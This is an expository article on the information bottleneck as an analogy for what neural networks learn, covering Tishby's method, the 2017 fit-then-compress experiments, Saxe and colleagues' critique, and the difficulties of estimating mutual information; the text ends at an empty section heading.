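# The information bottleneck as an analogy for what neural networks learn from their training

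## The information bottleneck and what the analogy claims

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it for problems such as speech recognition, where a recording holds far more detail than is needed to write down the words. Since 2015 the method has also served as an analogy for neural networks, the layered systems of adjustable numbers behind most present-day AI. In this analogy, a trained network acts like a good summary because it keeps the information in a photograph that is relevant to the answer and discards the rest.

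The people who train a network choose the training conditions: the data, labels, objective, architecture and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights). The trained network's hidden layers, which lie between input and output, turn each input into a pattern of activations that nobody designed. This pattern is the network's representation of the input, written T. The bottleneck would provide a rule for getting from the training conditions to T, and so explain why some networks do better than others on new data.

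### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy H(X) is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely pictures has 2. Mutual information, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning a second variable T, where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once T is known. It is symmetric in the two variables and equals zero exactly when they are independent. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that it also does not change under any one-to-one relabelling of the values. A layer's activations could be spread widely or packed closely together, and their mutual information with the input would be the same as long as distinct activations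 stayed distinct.

By the data processing inequality, if T depends on Y only through X, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, processing a photograph can lose information about its label but cannot add any. Each layer of a standard feedforward network receives only the previous layer's output, so information about either the input or the label cannot increase with depth.

A summary T of X is sufficient for Y when it keeps all the information X has about Y, that is, when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). This alone is a weak requirement, because X itself meets it. A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient summary. It then sorts the inputs into as few groups as possible without losing any information about Y. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, write that most joint distributions have no exact minimal sufficient summary, and they trace the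 bottleneck to this problem. Even where one exists, it may compress X very little, since two photographs rarely give exactly the same probabilities over labels and so rarely fall into the same group. The bottleneck relaxes the idea by letting T be a random function of X and lose some information about Y in exchange for enough compression.

### The 1999 method

Before the information bottleneck, the standard theory of lossy compression (rate distortion theory) required the user to start with a distortion function, a rule that scores how bad it is to replace a signal x with a codeword t. Tishby and colleagues objected that nobody knows the right rule for most interesting signals, and that choosing a rule arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features to keep. For example, a transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave because it keeps the words and discards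 the voice. That works for dictation, but not for identifying the speaker. They instead used a second variable, Y, to define which information is relevant. In the speech example, Y could be the transcript, which makes the words relevant, or the speaker's name, which makes the voice relevant.

The method then looks for the encoder, a set of probabilities p(t|x) for assigning inputs to codewords, that minimises

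I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term is the input information, which is how much T retains about X. The second is the label information, which is how much T reveals about Y. The multiplier β sets how many bits of input information we accept in exchange for one bit of label information. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

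Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a formula for the optimal encoder:

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β).

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The encoder therefore assigns each input, with high probability, to codewords that predict the same labels as the input does. The distortion rule, which the older theory required in advance, follows from the algebra. The formula does not give the encoder directly, because p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the encoder, so Tishby and colleagues alternate between updating the encoder and updating those two distributions. They proved that this procedure converges, but not that the solution it reaches is unique.

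For each β, the solution has one value of input information and one of label information. Plotted with input information on the horizontal axis, these pairs trace a curve in what is now called the information plane. No representation can lie above the curve, and *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) shades that region as inaccessible. The slope at any point is 1/β, so a high β corresponds to the flat end of the curve, where many more bits about the input add little information about the label. At certain critical values of β, the best representation changes in kind, for instance from one codeword to two.

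*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) observes that the choice of mutual information to measure both compression and relevance was at first based on intuition. A coding problem later gave a firmer reason for it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a sender who sees only a noisy version X of a source Y and transmits a short message to a receiver, who assigns probabilities to the values of Y and receives a logarithmic penalty for error. The lowest transmission rate that keeps the penalty within a given limit is the solution to a bottleneck problem. In this setting, there is a clear reason to limit the information kept about X, because the sender has to transmit it.

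### Four pictures

In a simple example, the input X is one of four equally likely pictures: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square or a blue square. The label Y is the shape. X then has 2 bits of entropy and Y has 1, and four simple representations score as follows.

| What T keeps | Input information | Label information | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
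| Shape only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower is better, so keeping shape alone is the best choice. Keeping both features predicts the label just as well but includes a useless bit, and keeping colour alone retains only that bit.

For a general β, the four scores are 2 − β, 1 − β, 1 and 0. The full copy always scores one bit worse than the shape code. The constant has the best score when β is below 1, ties with the shape code at β = 1, and loses to it when β is above 1. The best code changes abruptly in this example because the picture fully determines the label. With noisier labels, the curve can bend gradually, and intermediate codes can be the best choice for some values of β.

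Following earlier work, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun split the information that T carries about the input into two parts, I(X;T) = I(X;T|Y) + I(T;Y). The first part is superfluous, because it is what T still reveals about the input once the label is known. The second part is predictive. The full copy has one bit of each. Substituting the split into the objective gives I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1)I(T;Y). The solution changes at β = 1 because predictive information lowers this objective only when β is above 1.

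The encoder formula gives the same verdict by another route. A red circle and a blue circle have identical label probabilities, and p(t|x) depends on x only through those probabilities, so an optimal encoder must treat the two alike. Colour disappears at every β. (It disappears this cleanly only because colour is independent of shape here; correlated with the label, it would carry label information of its own.)

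### Rewarded outputs and unspecified features

A network trained to classify the same four pictures would usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss depends only on the network's outputs. Suppose one network's hidden layer encodes only shape (1 bit of information about the input), and another's encodes shape and colour (2 bits), but the second network's final weights on colour are zero. The two networks produce the same outputs, so they have the same loss on every picture. The objective therefore leaves open which features of the input the network represents. The architecture, optimiser and starting weights may well influence this, but nobody designed them to favour or exclude colour.

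Real networks carry features that their outputs hardly use. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs. Both rely heavily on texture to classify images. Yet linear classifiers trained on the activations of AlexNet's convolutional layers (the filtering layers before the final decision layers) identified an image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, measured before the last pooling step, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Someone judging only from the outputs would badly underestimate how much shape information these earlier layers hold. Shape became harder to read in the layers nearest the output, which suggests that the networks remove some of this information there.

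A feature can also be present in a representation without training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that colour, shape and texture could all be decoded well above chance from the upper layers of untrained versions of the same two architectures, and that colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For a feature as easy to decode as colour, then, presence in T is weak evidence that the training conditions required it, and its removal is what needs explaining.

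A network's architecture removes a good deal of information by itself. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from that layer's output, using nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of the nine, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. The best predictor of recovery was the number of directions of variation a layer had to compress into each output channel; its rank correlation with recovery ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Replacing the trained weights with random ones showed that the effect of training varied between architectures. The recovery score depends on the decoder, so it does not estimate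 mutual information, and it concerns each layer's own input, whereas the information bottleneck concerns the original image. Still, a layer may lose detail because it is narrow, regardless of the labels used in training.

### Fitting the method to a network

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed the bottleneck as the standard that hidden layers ought to meet. The correspondence goes term by term:

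| In the 1999 method | In a network trained in the ordinary way |
|---|---|
| X, the signal to summarise | The input, such as the pixels of a photograph |
| Y, the variable that defines relevance | The label |
| T, a codeword drawn at random given x | The activations of a hidden layer |
| β, the exchange rate set by the user | No setting |
| The joint distribution of X and Y, assumed known | A finite sample of labelled examples |
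| An algorithm that minimises the bottleneck objective | An optimiser that lowers prediction error |

X and Y apply well to neural networks. The choice of labels for the training data determines what counts as relevant, just as the choice between transcript and speaker's name does for speech.

The analogy fits T less closely. The 1999 encoder can be any set of probabilities, while a layer can compute only what its width, its weights and the layers before it allow. An ordinary trained network is also deterministic, so it gives the same activations each time for the same input. Tishby and Zaslavsky noted that getting close to the optimal curve requires randomness between the layers. And a network has many hidden layers, so there are many candidates for T.

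They used that last fact to give β a role. Moving to a deeper layer, they suggested, resembles lowering β, since each layer compresses further and may lose information about the label. They conjectured that the best positions for layers lie just past the critical values of β at which the optimal representation changes qualitatively. This lets β be interpreted after the fact, but no one sets it and it does not appear in the training objective. By contrast, β is an explicit input in networks built to optimise an approximation of the bottleneck objective, the variational information bottleneck. Even there, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) note in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* that each trained network realises a single β, and another trade-off usually means training another encoder.

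Ordinary training matches only the half of the bottleneck objective that rewards label information. Cross-entropy can never be lower than H(Y|T), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the layer, so a low loss guarantees high label information. Tavakoli and Bose include the short proof. In the four-picture task H(Y) is 1 bit, so a network with an average loss of 0.1 bits must have at least 0.9 bits of label information in every hidden layer its answer passes through. Nothing comparable holds for I(X;T), since ordinary training does not penalise input information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call reports of compression striking because the network has no explicit mechanism that encourages it. Any compression must therefore be a side effect of something else in the training conditions.

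Tishby and colleagues also assumed that they had the joint distribution, and left the problem of obtaining a good enough sample to learning theory. That problem is central for a network, which has only a sample to learn from. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun say this mismatch puts in question how optimal the bottleneck is in practice. For example, in a training set where no photograph occurs twice, each photograph completely determines its label, even if the label is mistaken, so memorising the photographs looks like perfect knowledge of Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky recognised this, and warned that a curve computed from the sample may be too optimistic, especially at its most detailed end.

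### Three claims in one analogy

The 2015 paper makes three different claims about deep neural networks (DNNs), and later argument has often run them together.

One claim is the normative one that a good representation would solve the bottleneck problem. Tishby and Zaslavsky write, "Optimally, DNNs should learn to extract the most efficient informative features". No measurement of a trained network can settle this claim. It needs an argument for penalizing each bit kept about the input. The coding problem's sender and receiver don't provide that argument, because nothing about a hidden layer's transmission calls for such a penalty. The claim also holds only relative to a label. If someone trains a network to name shapes and later reuses its hidden layer to name colours, the wasteful 2-bit code would have served them better.

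The descriptive claim is that trained networks come close to such a solution. The 2015 paper states this cautiously ("Arguably, DNNs learn to extract efficient representations"). Its authors saw no reason to believe that current training algorithms reach the optimum, but expected them to move toward it. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the bolder claim that ordinary training first fits the labels and then compresses the input. To test the descriptive claim, researchers need to estimate input and label information in trained networks and in untrained ones of the same architecture, to separate the effect of training from that of narrow layers. They should also compare the results with the optimal curve, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy consider the bottleneck problem seemingly impossible to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically, and especially from samples. With natural photographs,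 researchers can therefore test whether measured input information falls during training, but can hardly say how far a layer is from the best possible one.

The explanatory claim, which made the analogy famous, is that networks generalise, performing nearly as well on new data as on their training data, because they compress. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". They reasoned from a bound on how far label information estimated from n examples can exceed the true value. The permitted error grows in proportion to the number of distinct values T can take and shrinks with the square root of n. They then replaced that number with 2 to the power I(X;T), as an effective count. A bound of this kind limits the error for compact representations but does not show that less compact ones will fail, so the derivation does not establish that compression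 is necessary. Evidence for the explanatory claim would have to come from experiments that change how much a network compresses, hold the other training conditions as fixed as possible, and measure whether performance on new data changes as a result.

Some of these claims can also be false while others are true. If trained networks do not compress, compression cannot be the reason they generalise, but the bottleneck could still be a sound training method if a compression penalty were added. A network could lie on the optimal curve and still generalise for some other reason.

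## The claim that training first fits and then compresses

### Layers as successive bottlenecks

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the bottleneck to a network one layer at a time. For a hidden layer hᵢ, the signal to summarise is the previous layer, hᵢ₋₁, and the layer should make this quantity as small as possible:

I(hᵢ₋₁;hᵢ) + βI(Y;hᵢ₋₁|hᵢ).

The first term is the information that the layer keeps about the previous layer. The second is the information about the label that the previous layer had and this layer has lost. The raw input counts as layer zero and the network's output as the last layer, so the whole network is a chain of bottlenecks in which each layer summarises the one before it.

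In the example of the four pictures, if the first hidden layer keeps both shape and colour, a second layer that copies everything scores 2, one that keeps only shape scores 1, and one with a constant output scores β. Keeping only shape is best whenever β is above 1, as before. But if the first layer keeps only colour, the second can reach a perfect score of 0 by giving the same output for every picture, because its input contains no information about the label. A good score for one layer therefore means little unless the earlier layers have kept the information about the label.

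Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 proposal had no experiment behind it. They drew the path that the layers of a typical trained network might follow across the information plane, and labelled it hypothesised. The path runs from the detailed early layers of a finished network to its compact late ones, so it makes no prediction about the order in which a layer gains and loses information during training. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed the layers of real networks through training.

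### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to measure completely. Each input consisted of 12 binary digits, and the 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so X had 12 bits of entropy. The digits stood for 12 points on a sphere, and the yes-or-no label depended on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Because the researchers wrote the labelling rule themselves, they knew the joint distribution of X and Y and could calculate the optimal curve, which seems impossible for photographs.

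The network was also small, with fully connected layers that narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and finally 2. Each hidden unit summed its weighted inputs and applied tanh to the result, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. Training minimized cross-entropy.

To get a finite number of bits out of continuous activations, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins. For each of the 4,096 inputs, they recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into. The list of bin numbers for a whole layer served as its codeword T. Each input gives exactly one codeword, so the input information is the entropy of the codewords. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different codewords, and 1 bit if the inputs divide evenly between two codewords. The codeword for each input, combined with the known label probabilities, gives the label information.

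Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the procedure for 50 networks, each with new random starting weights and a new random training sample, and the networks followed similar paths. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained both label information and input information, moving up and to the right on the information plane. Over the remaining thousands of epochs, input information slowly fell and the layers moved left. Most of the training time therefore went into compression, after the network had already learned to fit most of its training labels. They also reported that the layers ended up on the optimal curve or very close to it, which is the strongest form of the descriptive claim.

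The size of the training set affected compression more than fitting. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* compared training on 5%, 45% and 85% of the 4,096 inputs (about 205, 1,840 and 3,480). Fitting looked much the same in each case. During compression, label information mostly kept rising with 85% of the inputs, but fell with 5%. Label information was calculated over all 4,096 inputs, so this fall was a real loss of knowledge about the labelling rule, and the paper itself compared it to overfitting. Even in the founding experiment, compression helped only when the sample was large enough to separate relevant detail from irrelevant detail.

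### How noise might erase detail

Nothing in the training objective rewarded compression, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the optimiser caused it. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate varies from one batch to the next. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the mean and standard deviation of the gradients in each layer.

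Early in training, the network makes similar mistakes on many examples, so different batches give similar gradients. The average gradient is large compared with the standard deviation across batches, and the weights move steadily toward lower error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this the drift phase and identify it with fitting.

Once the training error is small, the average gradient shrinks, but single batches still produce gradients in conflicting directions, so the ratio of the gradient's average to its standard deviation drops sharply. The weights now move mostly at random, like a particle diffusing through a liquid, except that the gradient still reverses any move that raises the training error by much. In this diffusion phase, the weights can move freely in some directions and very little in others.

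Physicists use the Fokker–Planck equation to describe how a cloud of diffusing particles spreads. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied it to the weights and argued that, given enough time, the weights settle into the most random distribution compatible with a low training error. From this they inferred that diffusion also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains given the layer, subject to the same limit on error. Because H(X) does not change, the layer's information about the input falls as far as that limit allows. The layer keeps its information about the label because losing it would raise the error. In the four-picture task, the weights on shape would stay roughly where they were, while the weights on colour would wander until colour was lost in the noise.

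They also concluded that the main advantage of extra layers is shorter training. For simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of information to remove, so dividing the removal among several layers takes less time. If each bit doubled the time, one layer would need 1,024 units of time to remove ten bits, whereas five layers removing two bits each would need only 20 units in total.

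The idea quickly reached the public. In the *Quanta Magazine* article *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, Wolchover (2017) presented it as helping to explain the puzzling success of deep learning and perhaps also how human brains learn.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

The most detailed criticism came from Saxe, Bansal and colleagues in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), a first version of which they presented at a conference in 2018. They reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then changed the activation function.

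A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it flattens out, or saturates, on only one side, while tanh saturates on both. A theory of deep learning has to cover ReLU because it is often the preferred choice in practice. Since ReLU activations have no upper limit, Saxe and colleagues trained the network first, then divided the range up to the largest activation that had occurred at any point into 100 equal bins.

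Each ReLU layer's information about the input rose throughout training. Only the final layer compressed, and it used sigmoid units, which saturate on both sides like tanh units. The tanh and ReLU networks both did well on new data.

The small artificial task and crude bins could have produced this difference. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced the bins with an estimator that treats each activation pattern as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud. Tanh layers again compressed and ReLU layers did not, although they ran this comparison only once because it took so much computation. On the original task, they also found modest compression with softsign, which saturates on both sides but more gently than tanh, and none with softplus, a smoothed ReLU.

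### One unit and 30 bins

To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to a single hidden unit, which is simple enough to work through with a table of the normal distribution. The input X is a standard normal variable, and the unit outputs tanh(wX), where w is its weight. As in the 2017 experiment, we sort the output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and let T be the bin number.

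Each input determines its bin, so I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the output lands in bin i. Tanh always increases, so we can convert each bin's edges to values of X and use the normal distribution to find pᵢ. For example, the highest bin starts at an output of 14/15, which tanh reaches when wX is about 1.684. At w = 1, 4.6% of inputs lie above that point. At w = 100, the threshold for X falls to 0.0168, and 49.3% of inputs lie above it.

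| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins | Binned input information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.15 bits |

At w = 0.1, 82% of the outputs fall in the four middle bins, around zero. At w = 1, the outputs spread so evenly that the information comes close to log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, the maximum for 30 bins. At w = 100, almost all the outputs fall in the two end bins, and you can tell little more from the bin number than whether the input was positive or negative. So as this unit's weight grows from 0.1 to 100, the input information rises and then falls, as in the 2017 experiment.

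However, the unit hasn't lost any information. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so anyone with the exact output could recover the exact input at every one of these weights. (The true mutual information is infinite throughout, which is a general difficulty with deterministic networks.) The information disappears only when the experimenter sorts the outputs into bins, which aren't part of the network. With a ReLU unit, the binned information keeps increasing as the weight grows. Half the inputs give outputs in the bin for zero, but the outputs for the other half spread further apart.

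Real tanh networks develop much like the single unit. Their weights start small, so the units operate where tanh is nearly linear and the network can compute little more than a linear function. For the network to learn anything more complicated, the weights have to grow until some units saturate. Saxe and colleagues plotted the activations in their copy of the 2017 network during training, and those in the last three layers eventually piled up in the end bins.

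A different spacing of the bins can reverse the result. Suppose we make the 30 bins equally wide in wX, from −50 to 50, instead of in the output. As the weight grows from 1 to 10, the measured information now rises from 1.01 bits to 3.63, whereas with the original bins it fell from 4.88 to 2.04. Saxe and colleagues applied a spacing of this kind to the whole tanh network, and the compression vanished from most layers. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, which is just enough to tell all 4,096 inputs apart. Compression remained only in the smallest, last layers near the end of training, where tanh had saturated so strongly that the computer rounded different activations to the same number.

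The single-unit example shows that a falling curve on such a plot is not, on its own, evidence that a network has discarded information. A layer with many units and inputs could still lose information by ignoring irrelevant inputs or by having units duplicate one another, neither of which is possible with one unit and one input. The pile-up of activations at −1 and 1 is also a real change in the network, even if the number of bits assigned to it is arbitrary. Inputs that share an end bin have nearly equal activations, so a little noise added to the layer would make them impossible to tell apart. Saxe and colleagues consider it unclear whether a representation's robustness to such noise affects how well the network generalises.

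### Training without noise

Compression could be real without diffusion causing it, so Saxe and colleagues tested the diffusion explanation separately. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each update from the whole training set. The updates then contain no randomness, so the weights cannot diffuse. Tanh networks trained this way still compressed about as strongly as those trained on one random example at a time, which should not happen if diffusion causes compression. ReLU networks did not compress under either procedure.

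The sharp drop in the gradient ratio was real but unrelated to compression. It appeared in both tanh and ReLU networks, on the original task and on MNIST. It even appeared in a network with a single linear hidden unit, which could not have been compressing because its weight grew throughout training. Saxe and colleagues give a simple explanation for the drop. The starting weights are small and all need to grow, so the gradient is consistent at first. Near the minimum, the average gradient over the data goes to zero by definition, but the standard deviation does not, because changing the weights could still reduce the error on particular examples.

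They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The maximum-entropy distribution describes how the weights differ between training runs, whereas H(X|T) is about different inputs to a single trained network, whose weights are fixed. In the four-picture task, diffusion might leave the weight on colour at 0.7 in one run and at −1.3 in the next. In both networks, red and blue pictures still produce different activations, so each network still carries the full bit about colour. To remove colour, the weight would have to end at zero, and nothing makes a random walk stop there.

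Compression occurred in the full-batch experiment, where the updates had no noise, so such noise is not necessary for the measured compression. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether noise ever contributes, because the tests covered small networks and a few tasks. Saxe and colleagues limit their conclusion to the cases they investigated.

### Networks whose generalisation can be calculated

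For most networks, researchers estimate both the input information and the error on new data. They can calculate both exactly for deep linear networks, in which every unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training still has some of the complications of ordinary networks, including overfitting.

Saxe and colleagues generated the data with a "teacher", a fixed linear rule with random weights and some noise added to its output. A "student" network with one or more hidden layers then learned from a sample of the teacher's inputs and outputs. The student's layers multiply together into a single set of weights. The student's expected error on new data depends only on how far these weights are from the teacher's and on the amount of unpredictable noise in the teacher's output. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the hidden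 layer only when calculating its information about the input, not during training. All the variables are then Gaussian, so the mutual information can be calculated from their covariances without binning.

One student network learned the rule well and overfitted very little. Another, with 100 inputs and 100 training examples, overfitted badly, as theory predicts when the two numbers match. Neither compressed. The tanh network, when trained on only 30% of the inputs, compressed substantially and overfitted modestly. Together with the original tanh and ReLU networks, which both generalised well, these cases cover every combination of compressing or not and generalising or not.

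Four combinations are enough to refute a general rule that networks generalise if and only if they compress, but they don't show how often the two go together in the networks people use. In the linear setting, all inputs also have the same variance and the teacher's weights are independent of one another, so no direction in the input stands out. Saxe and colleagues note that in real tasks the directions with the most variance may also be the most relevant, but they did not investigate this.

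### The defenders' answers

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed these findings while the conference version was under public review on OpenReview. They argued mainly that ReLU networks do compress and that poor estimates of mutual information had hidden the compression. The diffusion mechanism also remained in presentations of the theory. The abstract of an invited physics talk in March 2018, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the optimality of deep networks to noisy gradients and called the networks "provably optimal universal learning machines". It restricted the claim to problems that are "successively refineable", roughly those in which the best coarse summary can be built from the best detailed one.

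Better estimation would not be a complete answer, even if it revealed compression in ReLU networks. Saxe and colleagues calculated the mutual information in linear networks exactly, for the noise they assumed, and still found no compression phase. The result depends on the assumption about bins or noise that makes the mutual information finite, and a more accurate estimator leaves that assumption in place. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reviewed the exchange in 2020 and likewise attributed the compression phase to activation functions that saturate on both sides.

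Later measurements supported part of the defence. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev and colleagues used estimators that adapt to the activations and found that ReLU networks compress from some random starting weights and not from others. They also found compression with ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, none of which saturates on both sides. Saxe and colleagues' explanation therefore does not account for all measured compression. But the results did not support the claim that training first fits and then compresses. Some ReLU networks compressed first and fitted later or not at all, and the average over 50 starting points showed no distinct phases.

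Results from another estimator were similarly mixed. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) reports fitting followed by compression in fully connected networks with either tanh or ReLU, but no fitting phase in most layers of its convolutional networks. Shwartz-Ziv later worked with Alemi on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which mutual information is feasible to compute. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that they did not observe a compression phase there. Infinitely wide networks are an idealisation, so this result is weak evidence about any particular finite network, but it is another setting in which training does not need the phase.

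The claim that training generally has two successive phases has not held up, but a network can still discard irrelevant information while it is fitting. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, takes Saxe and colleagues to have rejected only a universal, separate compression phase at the end of training. One of Saxe and colleagues' experiments supports that reading. They gave a linear student 100 inputs, of which the teacher used only 30, so the other 70 were noise for the task. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly during training. Information about the other 70 grew at first and then shrank while the student was still learning the relevant ones. The total input information never showed a compression phase.

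## What is measured when a network is said to compress

### Why the exact value does not move

For a finite set of inputs to a deterministic network, I(X;T) equals H(T), as it did for the binned codewords. If the layer is also injective, meaning that different inputs give different activations, each activation pattern has the same probability as its input, so H(T) = H(X). I(X;T) is then 12 bits for the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 experiment, and about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) for 10,000 different photographs. Training cannot change this value as long as the layer stays injective.

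A network is very likely to be injective on a finite set of inputs, meaning that it gives different inputs different outputs. A unit gives two inputs x and x′ the same weighted sum only if its weights w satisfy w·(x − x′) = 0. These weights form a hyperplane, which has zero volume in the space of possible weights. A finite set of inputs has finitely many pairs, so with probability one, random weights lie on none of these hyperplanes. Tanh and sigmoid always increase, so they keep different sums different. The argument works even for a layer with a single unit. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore call the mutual information in such networks provably vacuous. ReLU is a partial exception, because it turns all negative sums into zero and can merge inputs permanently. But most activation functions increase over at least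 part of their range, and Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, argues that most networks keep all the examples in a dataset distinct.

In the four-picture task, suppose a single unit computes s + 0.001c, where s is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The four pictures produce four different values (1.001, 0.999, −0.999 and −1.001), so the unit has 2 bits of input information, as much as a layer with separate units for shape and colour.

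For continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input X and a layer's output T is typically infinite. If T is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of its infinitely many binary digits gives another bit about X. Amjad and Geiger proved that this also holds for layers with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units (leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero).

Label information doesn't change either. If every example in a dataset has its own activation pattern, the pattern identifies the example, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Every layer then sits at the same point of the information plane before, during and after training. To make layers move across the plane, researchers have to treat some different activations as the same by binning them, adding noise or limiting numerical precision.

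Geiger illustrates how a binned estimate depends on bin size, using 512 examples from four equally common classes and a layer with two units. Suppose the activations form one tight cluster per class. If each cluster fits into its own bin, the estimated input information is 2 bits. The estimate is close to zero if the bins are so large that most of the examples share one, and close to 9 bits if they are so small that nearly every example has its own. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as enlarging the bins. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations instead of binning them gives a similar estimate, which depends on the width of the noise rather than the width of the bins.

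### Noise that the network has to live with

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy stress that earlier experiments used noise or bins only for measurement. In Goldfeld and colleagues' network, each layer passes its noisy activations to the next, so any detail the noise obscures is lost to the network too. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights.

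The noisy network is useful only if it resembles the ordinary one. A convolutional network without noise made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images. With noise, the count was 50 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The internal representations also stayed similar when the noise was small.

Goldfeld and colleagues estimate the input information, which is the mutual information between the input and T, by subtracting one entropy from another. The first is the entropy of T across all inputs. To find it, they run all the inputs through the network and place a small Gaussian cloud around each resulting activation pattern, which gives the overall distribution of T. The second is the entropy of T when the input is known, which they find by running each input through many times with fresh noise.

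They proved a bound on the estimation error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples but grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. Any estimator needs exponentially many samples as the number of units grows. Even for the small 2017 network, the bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the plot's vertical scale. They used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference.

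Their simplest example has one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. During training, the unit learns to compute roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with a weight w that keeps growing. With noise of 0.01, we can work out the information at three stages:

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | Input information |
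|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 2 | 0.8 bits |

Information falls because the three inputs of the first class all end up at −1, where they can no longer be told apart. With much stronger noise, those three would be indistinguishable from the start, so the information would only rise as the two classes separate, and the same weights would show no compression.

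The full 2017 network behaved the same way. With tanh units and noise of 0.005, the fifth layer's information rose while its activations spread out, then fell once they began to cluster, around epoch 80. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a constraint that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most units from saturating. The clusters and nearly all the compression disappeared, while test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. ReLU networks hardly compressed, because activations that gathered at zero were offset by others that spread out along the positive axis. A purely linear version did compress, by projecting the inputs into a few clusters, so saturation is not the only possible cause of compression.

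The method becomes impractical for wider layers, and binning does not help. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit in the MNIST network without added noise just two bins, but a layer of 128 units still has 2¹²⁸ possible codewords, and almost all of the 10,000 images had different codewords in every layer throughout training. Yet the distances between activations showed obvious clustering. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers had largely separated the images by digit.

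### Bins that follow the activations

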